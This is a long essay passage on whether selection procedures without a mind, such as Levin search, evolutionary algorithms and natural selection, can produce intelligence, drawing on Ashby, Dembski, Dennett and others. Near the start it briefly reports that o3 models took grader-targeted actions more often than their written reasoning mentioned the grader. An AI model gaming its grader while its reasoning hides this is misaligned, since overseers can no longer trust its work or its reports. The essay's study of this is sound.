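A person can notice a fault without having anticipated it, but a fixed procedure rejects a program only for failing a condition that someone has already written into it. Someone who looked at the leap-year program might remember that 1900 was not a leap year, even if nobody had thought to test that year. Someone reading the code of a program that copies its answers from a file would see at once what was wrong.

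A person who relied on a model's written reasoning would miss some cases of reward-seeking. When the o3 versions took tests designed to reveal it, they mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

A picker also cannot make up for a very weak test. In the example with 2^40 wrong programs for every right one, someone who inspected one passing program a second would need about 35,000 years to inspect that many. If a better test left only 1,024 wrong programs for each right one, a picker could check them all in about 17 hours at a minute each. Automatic selection can reject far more programs than any person could read, but without a picker at the end, nobody is there to notice a fault that the test missed.

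## Who chooses the selection procedure

Once someone has set up a selection procedure, it can accept and reject programs on its own. But a sceptic can repeat the original objection about the set-up and say that perhaps the intelligence belongs to whoever chose the procedure. If another procedure chose it, the sceptic can ask who chose that one, and so on in an endless "selector regress".

### An algorithm for finding the algorithm

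*AI is not enough*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the simplest form of the regress. If some algorithm would solve a problem, either another algorithm or something non-algorithmic has to find it. An AI has only algorithms to work with, so it needs a second algorithm to find the first, a third to find the second, and so on. The poster concludes that something non-algorithmic must start the chain, and that AI alone could therefore never keep raising its own intelligence, because there would always be a better starting program that no known algorithm could find.

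The shortest reply from the commenters was that using one algorithm to pick another gives only "a 1-step regress". Program A must exist before it can pick program B, but A may have come to exist without anyone searching for it. A program that counts through all strings of bits is so simple that a person can write it in a minute, and a monkey would type it far sooner than it would type an intelligent program.

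One commenter thought the chain stops at a person. In practice, people try a few methods until one is good enough for their purpose, and nobody designed the people. Another commenter traced it further back, through human brains, culture and evolution to the laws of nature, which are algorithmic as far as anyone knows. The sceptic still has a picker at the start of the chain if it stops at a person, but not if it goes back to the laws of nature, unless somebody picked those laws.

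Even if the chain needs a non-algorithmic start, one may be enough. The same commenter imagined the "Finger of God" putting intelligence into a computer, which then designs a more intelligent computer, and so on. Everything after the first step could be algorithmic, so the regress is no reason to think that each later improvement needs another non-algorithmic step.

Another reply applies the same argument to non-algorithmic minds. If people solve problems by some non-algorithmic means, then by the poster's reasoning they would need another non-algorithmic means to find it, and eventually something algorithmic to start the chain. The poster answered that the chain could end in something fundamentally indeterminate, and cited quantum mechanics as a hint of this. But the poster had already dismissed as ridiculous the idea that the first algorithm appeared at random out of nowhere. If an indeterminate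 event can be the origin of non-algorithmic thought, then random typing by a monkey can also be the origin of an algorithm.

The poster also argued that an AI could never invent the natural numbers, because nothing simpler implies their axioms. The commenters replied that this confuses deriving axioms with finding them. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano didn't derive his axioms for arithmetic from simpler ones, but he still found them somehow, and an algorithm might do the same. A program that follows fixed rules can do more than each rule does alone, just as a computer that can add only 32-bit numbers in one operation can add much longer numbers by combining operations.

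The most useful exchange was about dovetailing, which runs every program a few steps at a time. The poster objected that this solves nothing, because someone must still select the program that works. A commenter answered that the computer can check every output as it appears. In a 3-SAT problem, for instance, it can check each output against the conditions given in the problem. Anyone who states a well-defined problem has therefore already supplied a checker, and the rest of the procedure is the same for every such problem.

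### Ashby's two-stage selection

A sceptic may reply that the person who states the problem has then done the selecting. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby considered a similar objection, that a selecting device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can.

Ashby compared this with a medieval engineer who might have argued that no machine could amplify a man's strength, because no machine gives out more work than someone puts into it. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps all the wheels of a factory turning. This doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because the coal releases far more energy when it burns than the stoker uses to lift it.

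Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener who wants to remove stones from soil picks a sieve with a suitable mesh, and the sieve then separates out the stones without the gardener examining them. Similarly, the directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who selects the rest of the staff.

Ashby quantifies this with an example in which he needs to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of log2(50,000), or 15.6 bits.

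Ashby's amplifier doesn't create selection out of nothing. It lets a small choice bring a large source of selection into play, just as the stoker uses coal he didn't make. In the telephone directory example, the extra bits come from the directory, which contains knowledge that people collected. But the source need not be anyone's knowledge. The sieve works because some stones are bigger than its holes, whether or not anyone knows which ones.

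The Homeostat, a machine Ashby had already built, has four boxes of components that act on one another, and four needles that should stay in the centre. A bystander can set the connections in any way. If the needles don't settle, the machine uses a table of random numbers to change the conditions inside the boxes until they do. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of conditions this way without working out which would restore stability. If only one suits a particular setting of the connections, the machine makes a selection of about 18 bits that Ashby never made.

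Ashby anticipated the objection that the designer had still supplied all the combinations. He answered that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table and would never run out of variety. He left the combinations to chance and specified the test they had to pass, which was that the needles must be stable in the centre.

He hoped that such machines would one day solve social problems. The designer might ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would look for a way to organise it. The leap-year program is a warning, because many miserable societies could meet those three conditions.

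Ashby knew that trying every combination could take far too long. If an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, an exhaustive search at one combination a second would take more than 10^1992 years. If the searcher could test each component separately, 100,000 tests would be enough, which would take little more than a day.

Only some problems can be divided like this, and only some are continuous. In a continuous problem, similar candidates get similar results, so a sample of them is a guide to the rest. Ashby thought continuity was common in nature and had helped evolution. Chess is an exception, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of the position.

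The designer's knowledge can also help. In one of Ashby's examples, a searcher looks for a black square on a board. If the black squares are placed at random, the search takes about 3.6 tries on average. If the searcher knows that some quarters of the board are chequered and the others are all white, they can move to another quarter after two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4.

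In a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, Ashby argued that it could if it learned from experience. The environment then supplies part of the design. This explains how a device can do more than its designer knew how to do, but only if the device can learn something useful from its environment.

### What it costs to find a good search

A search needs help to do better than blind guessing, and Dembski and Marks (2010) call this help "active information" in *The Search for a Search*. A searcher who has none must first look for a good search, which Dembski and Marks argue is no easier than the original problem.

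One of their examples uses a grid of sixteen squares, with the target in the bottom right corner. Method A picks at random from the four squares on the right-hand edge, and method B from the twelve squares in the bottom three rows. A searcher who tosses a coin between A and B finds the target with probability

(1/2 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 1/12) = 1/6.

A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/16, so knowing to use method A or B is worth 1.41 bits. If the target is in the bottom left corner instead, method A never finds it, so the probability of success falls to 1/24 and the same belief about which methods to use is worth −0.59 bits.

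If the searcher knows nothing about which methods are good, choosing among them doesn't help. Averaged over all possible searches, the chance of success is the same as for a blind guess. Call this chance p, and suppose that a share f of the searches succeed with a probability of at least q. These searches contribute at least f × q to the average, so f can't be more than p/q. Singling out one of them therefore takes at least log2(q/p) bits, which is the active information provided by a search that succeeds with probability q. *The Conservation of Information*, a paper on Dembski's website, compares information to money, which obeys strict accounting principles and has to come from somewhere.

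*The Search for a Search* also proves a stronger result, that the difficulty of finding a search grows exponentially with the saving it provides. On a grid of K squares with one target, the share of searches that succeed with probability at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). The table applies this formula to the sixteen squares.

| Chance of success wanted | Active information | Share of searches at least this good | Cost of finding one |
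|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 | 38% | 1.4 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.3% | 6.2 bits |
| 1/2 | 3 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 15 bits |
| 3/4 | 3.6 bits | 1 in a billion | 30 bits |

These figures are much higher than necessary, since four bits are enough to specify the target square. They are high because the theorem counts any way of dividing the chances among the squares as a "search" and gives every division equal weight. Few divisions put half the chance on one particular square, so a search that does so is rare, but it may still be easy to describe. For a 1,000-bit program, the formula gives 2^1000 − 1 bits for a search with an even chance of success, although writing out the program takes only 1,000 bits. The simpler bound, log2(q/p), gives a more sensible 999 bits.

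Dembski and Marks also remark that, when nothing is known about the target, any assumption about it makes a search worse than random on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, because one would expect all searches to do equally well. The discrepancy comes from averaging bits instead of successes. Suppose a search puts half its chance on one of the sixteen squares and divides the rest equally. If the target is equally likely to be on any square, the search still succeeds one time in sixteen. But its average active information is about −0.66 bits. The chance on each of the other fifteen squares is nearly halved, and together they lose more bits than the favoured square gains.

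The theorem also doesn't apply to a searcher who is willing to make enough tries. Dembski and Marks treat a series of blind tries as a single try in a larger space, which succeeds if the series contains the target. On the grid, sixteen blind tries without repetition always contain it. There is no active information to account for, so nobody has to search for a search. The searcher only has to recognise the target when it turns up, which is the checker's job. Large problems take an enormous amount of time to search this way, but the searcher doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

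### The no-free-lunch theorem

A search method has to exploit a pattern in the problem to be faster than blind search. David Wolpert and William Macready made this precise in the no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997. Häggström's *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* explains the theorem clearly.

The theorem concerns a finite set V of candidates and a finite set S of possible scores. A scoring function assigns one score to each candidate, so there are |S|^|V| such functions, where |S| and |V| are the sizes of the two sets. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use all the scores it has seen to choose the next. According to the theorem, if an event depends only on the first k scores, such as finding a score above 90 within k tries, its probability averaged over all scoring functions with equal weight is the same for every algorithm.

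Suppose, for example, that each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, and a player may open two of them. Anna always opens boxes 1 and 2. Ben opens box 1 and, if it is empty, opens box 3. There are eight possible arrangements of prizes, and each player finds a prize in six of them. But if boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, only four arrangements are possible, and Anna finds a prize in two of them and Ben in three. Ben's rule is better in this case because an empty box 1 means that box 2 is empty too.

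Häggström points out that averaging over all functions with equal weight is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. The scores seen so far then can't be used to predict the others, so it doesn't matter which candidate the algorithm checks next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck lying face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

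In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski used the theorem to argue against evolution. He claimed that blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal, and by the theorem no algorithm does better than blind search on average. If natural selection succeeds, he argued, then someone must have chosen the algorithm or the problem so that the two fit.

Häggström accepts the theorem but denies that real organisms resemble its average case. If they did, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, and given the rate at which human DNA mutates, none of us would be here. In reality, similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness (how well an organism survives and reproduces). Häggström calls this clustering. He thinks it can be explained without a designer, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout science.

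The average case is also unlike the tests that people write for programs. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, 20-bit strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign each a pass or a fail. Fewer than 2^10,000 of these can be described in under 10,000 bits. Almost all the tests in the theorem's average are therefore huge lists of arbitrary verdicts. An algorithm's failure on such lists is no evidence that it will do badly on the tests people write, though it may still do badly on them.

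Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, replies similarly to a 2024 paper by van Rooij and coauthors, which claimed to prove that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data. As Gyges describes it, their argument relies on the roughly 10^270 situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges answers that most of these are nonsense that an algorithm is unlikely to produce. Sensible behaviours resemble one another, so a learner doesn't have to deal with each one separately. Van Rooij's argument would also seem to rule out phone autocorrect.

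### How much structure physics supplies

If problems have structure, a sceptic can ask who put it there. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, answer that for evolution the ordinary laws of physics supply it. They were responding to a later paper that Dembski and Marks wrote with Winston Ewert, and they accept its theorems but dispute what follows from them.

Their model is a simple organism with 1,000 letters of DNA. Each letter can change to any of three others, so the organism has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. At every step it moves to the fittest neighbour, unless it is already fitter than all of them. If it starts at a random sequence, one step makes it about 3,001 times as likely as a blind guess to be at the fittest sequence, however fitness varies among the sequences. Moving to fitter neighbours is enough to make the organism's search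 far better than the average of all possible searches.

By itself, however, this contributes little. There are 4^1000 sequences, so specifying one takes 2,000 bits, and a factor of 3,001 provides less than 12 of them. Nearly all the rest has to come from a smooth relation between DNA and fitness. If each letter affected fitness independently, the organism could improve one letter at a time and reach maximum fitness from any starting sequence in at most 1,000 steps.

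Felsenstein and English argue that physics makes the relation between sequence and fitness fairly smooth, because most forces weaken with distance, so most parts of an organism interact only slightly. They also point out that evolution doesn't have to find the fittest possible sequence. English simulated the worst case, in which every sequence has a random fitness, and ran the organism until no neighbouring sequence was fitter. It typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98 percent of all sequences.

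Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), a post on a blog that defends evolutionary biology, quotes Ewert's response. Ewert agreed that weak long-range interactions would be "a source of some active information", but doubted that they could supply enough to account for living things. He said he had no proof of this, and that Felsenstein hadn't shown the opposite. They still disagree about how much of the selection physics can supply. If it can supply some, a successful search doesn't by itself show that a mind chose the search, and the theorems set no upper limit on the amount.

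The amount of fine-tuning still matters. Jeavons, writing from a computer science perspective, argues that experience with evolutionary algorithms strengthens the claim that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning.

### Dembski's 2025 restatement

Dembski returned to the argument in 2025 with a monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information". In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he presents the conservation of information as a law of nature. Like the second law of thermodynamics, it is supposed to rule out certain events. Mind Matters (2025) reports his example of someone hunting for an Easter egg while a guide calls out "warmer" or "colder". The calls make the search easier, but Dembski asks where the guide got the information.

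In this example, the guide must know where the egg is. But a metal detector can lead someone to a buried coin even if the person who built it doesn't know where any coins are. If a coin could be in any of 1,024 places, a detector that leads straight to it supplies ten bits, and it will supply ten more for the next coin. These bits come from the coin's effect on the detector, just as the sieve's bits come from the sizes of the stones.

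Dembski can still ask why the world contains regularities that make detectors possible. In January 2025 he asked this about biologist Richard Dawkins's "Mount Improbable", whose gentle slopes represent the small steps by which evolution reaches complex forms. Dembski wrote that such a mountain "may itself be improbable". *Conservation of arguments*, published on Panda's Thumb the next month, replies that gentle slopes are improbable only if every possible landscape is equally likely, and that physics makes smooth ones vastly more likely. Genes that affect earwax, for example, generally have little effect on the kidneys, because the two develop at different times and places.

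This leaves the question of why the laws of physics are as they are, which Felsenstein and English suggest taking up with cosmologists. According to *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* on Panda's Thumb, Marks has described "a regress of information sources" that points to an intelligent designer as the ultimate source. In *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast ID the Future, Dembski allows three possible origins: information present from the beginning ("frontloading"), brute chance, and an irreducible intelligence.

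But an intelligence that needs no explanation is no better as a stopping point than a law that needs none. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, an earlier version of his paper, observes that the question "who designed the designer?" moves the problem only one step. Anyone who lets the chain of explanation end needs a separate reason to end it with a mind.

Dembski's monograph begins with the claim that evolutionary algorithms output only information that someone programmed into them. *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum discussion, disputes this with an example. Sal Cordova, a critic of evolution, had insisted that a genetic algorithm was only repeating what its programmer had put in, but he failed to find the solution that the algorithm found.

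Dembski's claim is true in one sense, which the example doesn't refute. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes, hides them, and asks for the factors of the 600-digit product. Only one pair of numbers greater than 1 works, so the question determines the answer. A program that finds the factors adds no information that wasn't implicit in the question, but the person who wrote the program may be unable to name them. Ashby's critic, who says that a device selects only what its designer made it to select, could therefore be right that the design implies the selection but wrong about what the designer can do.

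### Where a designer's knowledge can get in

For any particular selection procedure, we can look in five places to check how much of the answer its designer supplied. The table lists the ways a designer could cheat and compares them with a Levin search for the factors of 8,051.

| Place | How a designer could supply the answer | In a Levin search for the factors of 8,051 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Make the right program a single short instruction | A general-purpose language, chosen before the number |
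| Checker | Compare each output with a stored answer | Multiplies two numbers and compares the product with 8,051 |
| Starting point | Begin at or near the right program | Begins with the shortest programs |
| Choice of problem | Try many problems and report only the successes | Someone chose a number small enough to factor |
| Stopping rule | Watch the outputs and stop at a good one | Stops at the first output that the checker accepts |

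A designer can easily hide an answer in the programming language. Levin search gives short programs most of its running time, so if the designer defines the instruction "0" to mean a particular 1,000-bit program, the search will find that program almost at once. Counting the language as part of the procedure exposes this. If an interpreter for the designer's language takes c bits in an ordinary language, any program in the designer's language has an equivalent in the ordinary one that is at most c bits longer, so the special language can speed up the search by a factor of at most about 2^c. An interpreter for the rigged language has to contain the hidden program, so it needs roughly 1,000 bits unless that program has a shorter description.

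Honest languages contain useful knowledge too. A commenter on *AI is not enough* pointed out that rules of grammar and data types let a computer throw out many faulty programs without running them. The commenter also mentioned Macho, a University of Illinois system that builds small programs from manual pages and a large body of example code. Programmers wrote those examples, so they deserve part of the credit for what Macho builds.

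A good way to test a checker is to try it on another problem of the same kind. The multiplication checker still works, but one that compares outputs with the stored answers 83 and 97 does not. A selection procedure can also contain knowledge of what to look for without storing any answers, as Legg and Hutter's score contains their theory of intelligence.

Levin search's starting point doesn't reveal any particular answer, but using it is a bet that the problem has a short solution. If all possible checkers were equally likely, trying short programs first would, on average, find an acceptable program no sooner than trying them in any other order. Starting with short programs helps only because many problems that interest people have comparatively short solutions. The starting point can matter much more for a search that improves one candidate step by step. For example, Felsenstein and English's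 organism needs only one step if someone places it next to the fittest sequence.

The choice of problem can contribute bits even when the procedure is fair. If someone runs a search on 1,024 problems and reports only the one it solved, that choice may account for up to ten bits of the apparent success. The remedy is to choose the problems before running the search, or to report the failures too.

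The stopping rule can make a person part of the selection. Someone who tries several methods and stops when a result looks good enough is using judgement while the search runs. Levin search involves no such judgement because it stops at the first output that passes the checker, but a weak checker will often end the search too early.

Levin chose the procedure, and devising it took intelligence. But he chose it once, for all well-defined problems, without knowing their answers. Suppose that a machine picks 2,000 pairs of primes at random, each from about a million possible pairs, and reveals only their products. Recovering all the pairs requires 40,000 bits of selection, and Levin search can do it with a single multiplication checker. If each pair has a 20-bit program that can print it and pass the check within 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs less than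 two and a half hours to recover them all. Nobody knew the pairs before the search, so nobody could have built them into the procedure.

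## Natural selection as a selector without a mind

Levin search runs without anyone picking the program, but a person had to invent the search. A sceptic can therefore ask for a selection procedure that nobody invented, and for evidence that it has produced something intelligent. Natural selection seems to meet both demands.

Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, found this outrageous. He wrote in 1868 that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that its followers must believe that to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd (*In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, 2001).

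### Dawkins's weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins gave an imaginary monkey a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. He asked how long the monkey would take to type a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, so it is one of 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings. Singling it out takes 133 bits of selection.

Dawkins then wrote a program that reaches the line by a different route:

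1. Start with a random string of 28 characters.
2. Copy the string many times, with a small chance of an error at each character.
3. Compare every copy with the target line and keep the closest one.
4. Go back to step 2 with that copy.

In the first run that Dawkins published, the program took 43 generations.

| Generation | String | Characters that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WDLTMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P | 3 |
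| 10 | MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P | 11 |
| 20 | MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL | 20 |
| 30 | METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL | 24 |
| 40 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL | 27 |
| 43 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL | 28 |

With 100 copies in each generation, 43 generations would produce only 4,300 strings. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even if 10^40 creatures had each typed one random string, the chance that any of them typed the weasel line would be about 57 percent.

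The program is fast because its checker gives credit for each correct letter. If the checker tested only whether the whole line was right, keeping the best copy wouldn't help, and the program would need about as many tries as the monkey.

The program is a poor reply to the objection about the picker, however, because its checker contains the answer. Someone who wants a different sentence has to type that sentence into the program first. The 133 bits come from the stored line, just as the crossword sheet's correctness came from the answer key. Dawkins made the same criticism, calling the model misleading because it judges each generation by its resemblance to a distant target, and added, "Life isn't like that." The program does answer someone who thinks that evolution has to assemble an eye or a wing by chance in a single step.

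### Survival names no target

Dawkins also wrote a program that draws figures he called biomorphs. In each generation, a person chooses one of several slightly different figures to breed from. The program stores no target, but a person still does the selecting, and Dawkins called the process artificial selection. Other people later wrote programs that evolved simulated spider webs and scored each web by the flies it caught. These programmers had to specify the purpose of a web, but they didn't have to specify a good design.

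Natural selection doesn't even need a score, and nobody has to compare organisms with a description of a good one. Genes that help a body survive also survive, because they are inside it. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory* lists the conditions for this: things copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, some of the errors affect how well the copies reproduce, space and resources are limited, and the environment stays fairly stable. If a mutation gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring than their rivals and starts in one individual in a million, half the population will have it after about 1,400 generations, leaving luck aside.

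In natural selection, copying errors generate the candidates, and survival and reproduction check them. *The Things We Do* quotes Dawkins as writing that natural selection "has no mind and no mind's eye". It cannot keep a useless half-finished organ just because the finished one would be valuable.

Dennett quotes the science writer William Poundstone, who put the chance of typing *Hamlet* at random at 1 in 50^150,000. Poundstone observed that crediting Shakespeare "only transfers the problem", because Shakespeare also had to come from an early universe that contained no playwrights. If a picker with good judgement explains how such an improbable play came to exist, the picker still needs explaining, and the best explanation of human judgement is that natural selection produced the brains that exercise it. Natural selection's search depended on the smoothness that, according to Felsenstein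 and English, ordinary physics supplies, so the explanation leads back to physics rather than to another picker.

Natural selection also did not favor intelligence for its own sake. Intelligence arose in a few lineages because it happened to help organisms survive and reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. Most organisms alive today have no brain. There are some 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, and fewer than 10^10 people.

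### Campbell's substitutes for death

Selection by death is slow and wasteful. An animal that walks off a cliff learns nothing from it, and its death does little to adapt the species. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960) that animals have evolved faster internal checks that partly replace death.

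Campbell's theory requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the selected ones. The variations are "blind" in that they are produced without advance knowledge of which will work, though some may be more likely than others. Cziko quotes Campbell's claim that this process "is fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

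In a later essay, Campbell argued that even sight relies on trial and error, though it seems not to, since an animal that can see a cliff doesn't have to try walking off it. He compared sight to a ship's radar. A ship without radar could explore a harbour by bumping into things. Radar sends out a beam in all directions, and the beam bounces off whatever the ship would have hit. The trial and error still takes place, but with the beam instead of the ship, and eyes use light in a similar way.

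Suppose a path forks ten times, and at each fork one branch ends at a cliff. If 1,024 blind animals chose at random, we would expect one to reach the end. A sighted animal gets there on its first attempt, so its eyes have supplied ten bits of selection. Those bits came from the cliffs, just as a sieve's bits come from the sizes of the stones. They were not in the animal's genes, because the path may be newer than the species. Natural selection supplied the eye, because animals with worse eyes died more often.

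The same reasoning applies to memory and thought, which Cziko's *The Development and Functioning of Thought* presents as the "substitute trial and error" in Campbell's hierarchy of knowledge processes. A person can imagine taking the left branch, foresee the fall and reject the idea. People also bring knowledge to most problems instead of trying things at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts this but, following Campbell, holds that the knowledge came from earlier trial and error. On this view, each selector was itself selected by an earlier one, except the first, death, which nobody had to select.

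Campbell's claim about "all" knowledge is too strong. Cziko gives the example of a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock and cuts it along the marks the lock leaves, so that the key fits without anyone trying a series of wrong keys. Cziko calls this instruction, because the environment shapes the key directly, and he puts the usual method of training neural networks in the same class. But he argues that any such mechanism that can produce new adaptations must itself have come from earlier selection, a weaker claim that is still enough to answer the regress.

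Gabora (2013) objects to the theory as an account of creativity. As Picasso sketched for *Guernica*, each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next, so he was not selecting the fittest from one generation of rivals. This is a good reason to doubt that a painter's mind works like a population of animals. The objection doesn't affect the claim about the mind's origins, since natural selection could have produced a mind that revises its standards as it works.

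### Valéry's two inventors

The French poet Paul Valéry said that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. He thought that genius belongs mostly to the one who chooses. The objection to the monkeys argument also gives more weight to choosing than to generating, although Valéry placed both roles in one person's mind.

Dennett takes up the remark in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). The law of effect is the psychological principle that animals repeat actions that brought them rewards. Dennett compares it to natural selection. An animal tries various responses more or less arbitrarily, and rewards make some of them more frequent. In Dennett's metaphor, death "delegated its selective function to pain". Natural selection has already determined what counts as a reward, because animals that found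 poison pleasant left few descendants.

An animal that learns only from rewards has to perform an action before it can learn from it. Dennett therefore supposes that some animals have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that accepts or rejects possible actions before the animal tries them. He quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such an arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Most inner environments that arose by mutation would have been useless or harmful, but animals with a good one would learn faster and more safely.

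Psychology cannot explain intelligence by putting a clever little person in charge of the inner environment, because that assumes the intelligence it is supposed to explain. Dennett avoids this problem by breaking the chooser into parts. A programmer might first imagine a chess program as a committee, with one member who proposes moves and another who judges them. The judge is still intelligent, so the programmer divides its job among less intelligent members, who count pieces or look for threats, and then divides their jobs in turn. Eventually the members only add numbers or pick the larger of two, which a machine can do, so if the resulting program runs, no intelligence remains unexplained.

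On this view, the picker may well need intelligence to recognise a good program, as the objection's second premise says, but that intelligence may itself consist of many choices that need none. To argue that every chooser can be divided this way, Dennett relies on two assumptions that he calls unprovable but very reasonable. One is that a complete psychology is possible in principle. The other is Church's thesis, roughly that a computer can carry out any procedure that a person could follow without using insight. Someone who thinks that human judgement will never be explained can reject the first.

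Dennett also argues that all genuine learning must involve generating and testing. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information that distinguishes this design from others must come from somewhere. If a teacher supplies all of it, the system hasn't redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, an earlier process did the designing. Otherwise, some of the information must come from something arbitrary, such as a random event or an unplanned experience. Such contributions will improve the design more often than by chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, so it needs both a generator and a checker. Dennett describes this argument as intuitive and sketchy.

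Dennett thinks Valéry's view that the chooser is the genius is often false. Some collaborators have so few bad ideas that their editors are "virtual yes-men", while others need a severe editor. The editor supplies one bit of selection if half of a partner's ideas are good, and about ten bits if only one in a thousand is.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, agrees that selection comes first overall but disputes that learning must work by generating and testing. His example is classical conditioning, as in Pavlov's dogs, which came to expect food when they heard a bell. A very simple circuit can do this. Suppose one neuron fires when food arrives and triggers a second neuron, which makes the animal salivate. A third neuron fires at the sound of the bell, but its connection to the second is too weak to trigger it. If connections strengthen between neurons that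 fire together, the bell will eventually trigger salivation by itself. The animal learns this without trying out responses and rejecting the ones that fail.

Surveys of animal learning suggest that classical conditioning evolved before learning by reward. Researchers have found classical conditioning in most major groups of animals, including a worm with 302 neurons, while learning by reward seems to be rarer and to have evolved several times. Godfrey-Smith is cautious about where learning seems to be absent, since researchers may not have run the right experiments. If the pattern is real, the first kind of learning that natural selection produced was not itself a form of selection. Dennett could reply that strengthening one connection rather than another is a kind of selection, but it is hard to think of any learning that wouldn't meet that standard.

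### Who wrote *Spamlet*?

Dennett argues that Shakespeare can deserve credit for *Hamlet* even if mindless selection produced Shakespeare. He imagines that Dr. Frankenstein builds a robot called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in the robot's memory, Frankenstein is the author. If the robot only corrected the spelling, it contributed very little. But suppose Frankenstein gave it artificial memories and a wish to write plays, and it then drafted scenes, threw most of them out and revised the rest in ways he could not foresee. Dennett would call that robot the author because it did most of the work.

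He says the same of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, since nobody on the IBM team could have won those games. Credit depends on where the searching took place, so evolution gets credit for Shakespeare's brain and Shakespeare for the play, because natural selection never tried out any lines of verse.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

Some philosophers and engineers conclude that if a process with no understanding produced human intelligence, then engineers, who have some understanding, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to the history of flight, in which birds and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

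Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both begin as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.

One version of the argument claims that if evolution could solve a problem without great difficulty, engineers will not find it extremely difficult, using whatever method they choose. The other claims that computers will soon be fast enough to simulate as much evolution as it took to produce intelligence. Neither conclusion follows from a mindless process's success alone, because the process might have been extraordinarily lucky.

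### One planet in 10^1000

Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. If there are enough planets, it will still appear on some of them. The inhabitants of those planets will look into their past and find that evolution produced intelligence, just as they would if it did so on almost every planet. Anyone who can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved, so it seems we can't infer from our existence alone whether this happens often or almost never.

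If natural selection produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000, it leaves 3,322 bits of selection unsupplied. The number of planets would make up the difference, just as selling enough lottery tickets produces a winner. Evolution on Earth would then resemble a lucky monkey more than a reliable selection procedure. It would still have produced intelligence without a mind, which is enough to answer the sceptic, but its success would give engineers no encouragement.

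Whether our existence is uninformative depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. You were certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number, so the probability of heads is one half.

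The self-indication assumption implies that we should strongly favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers like us. There could be as many as 10^1000 times more, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable.

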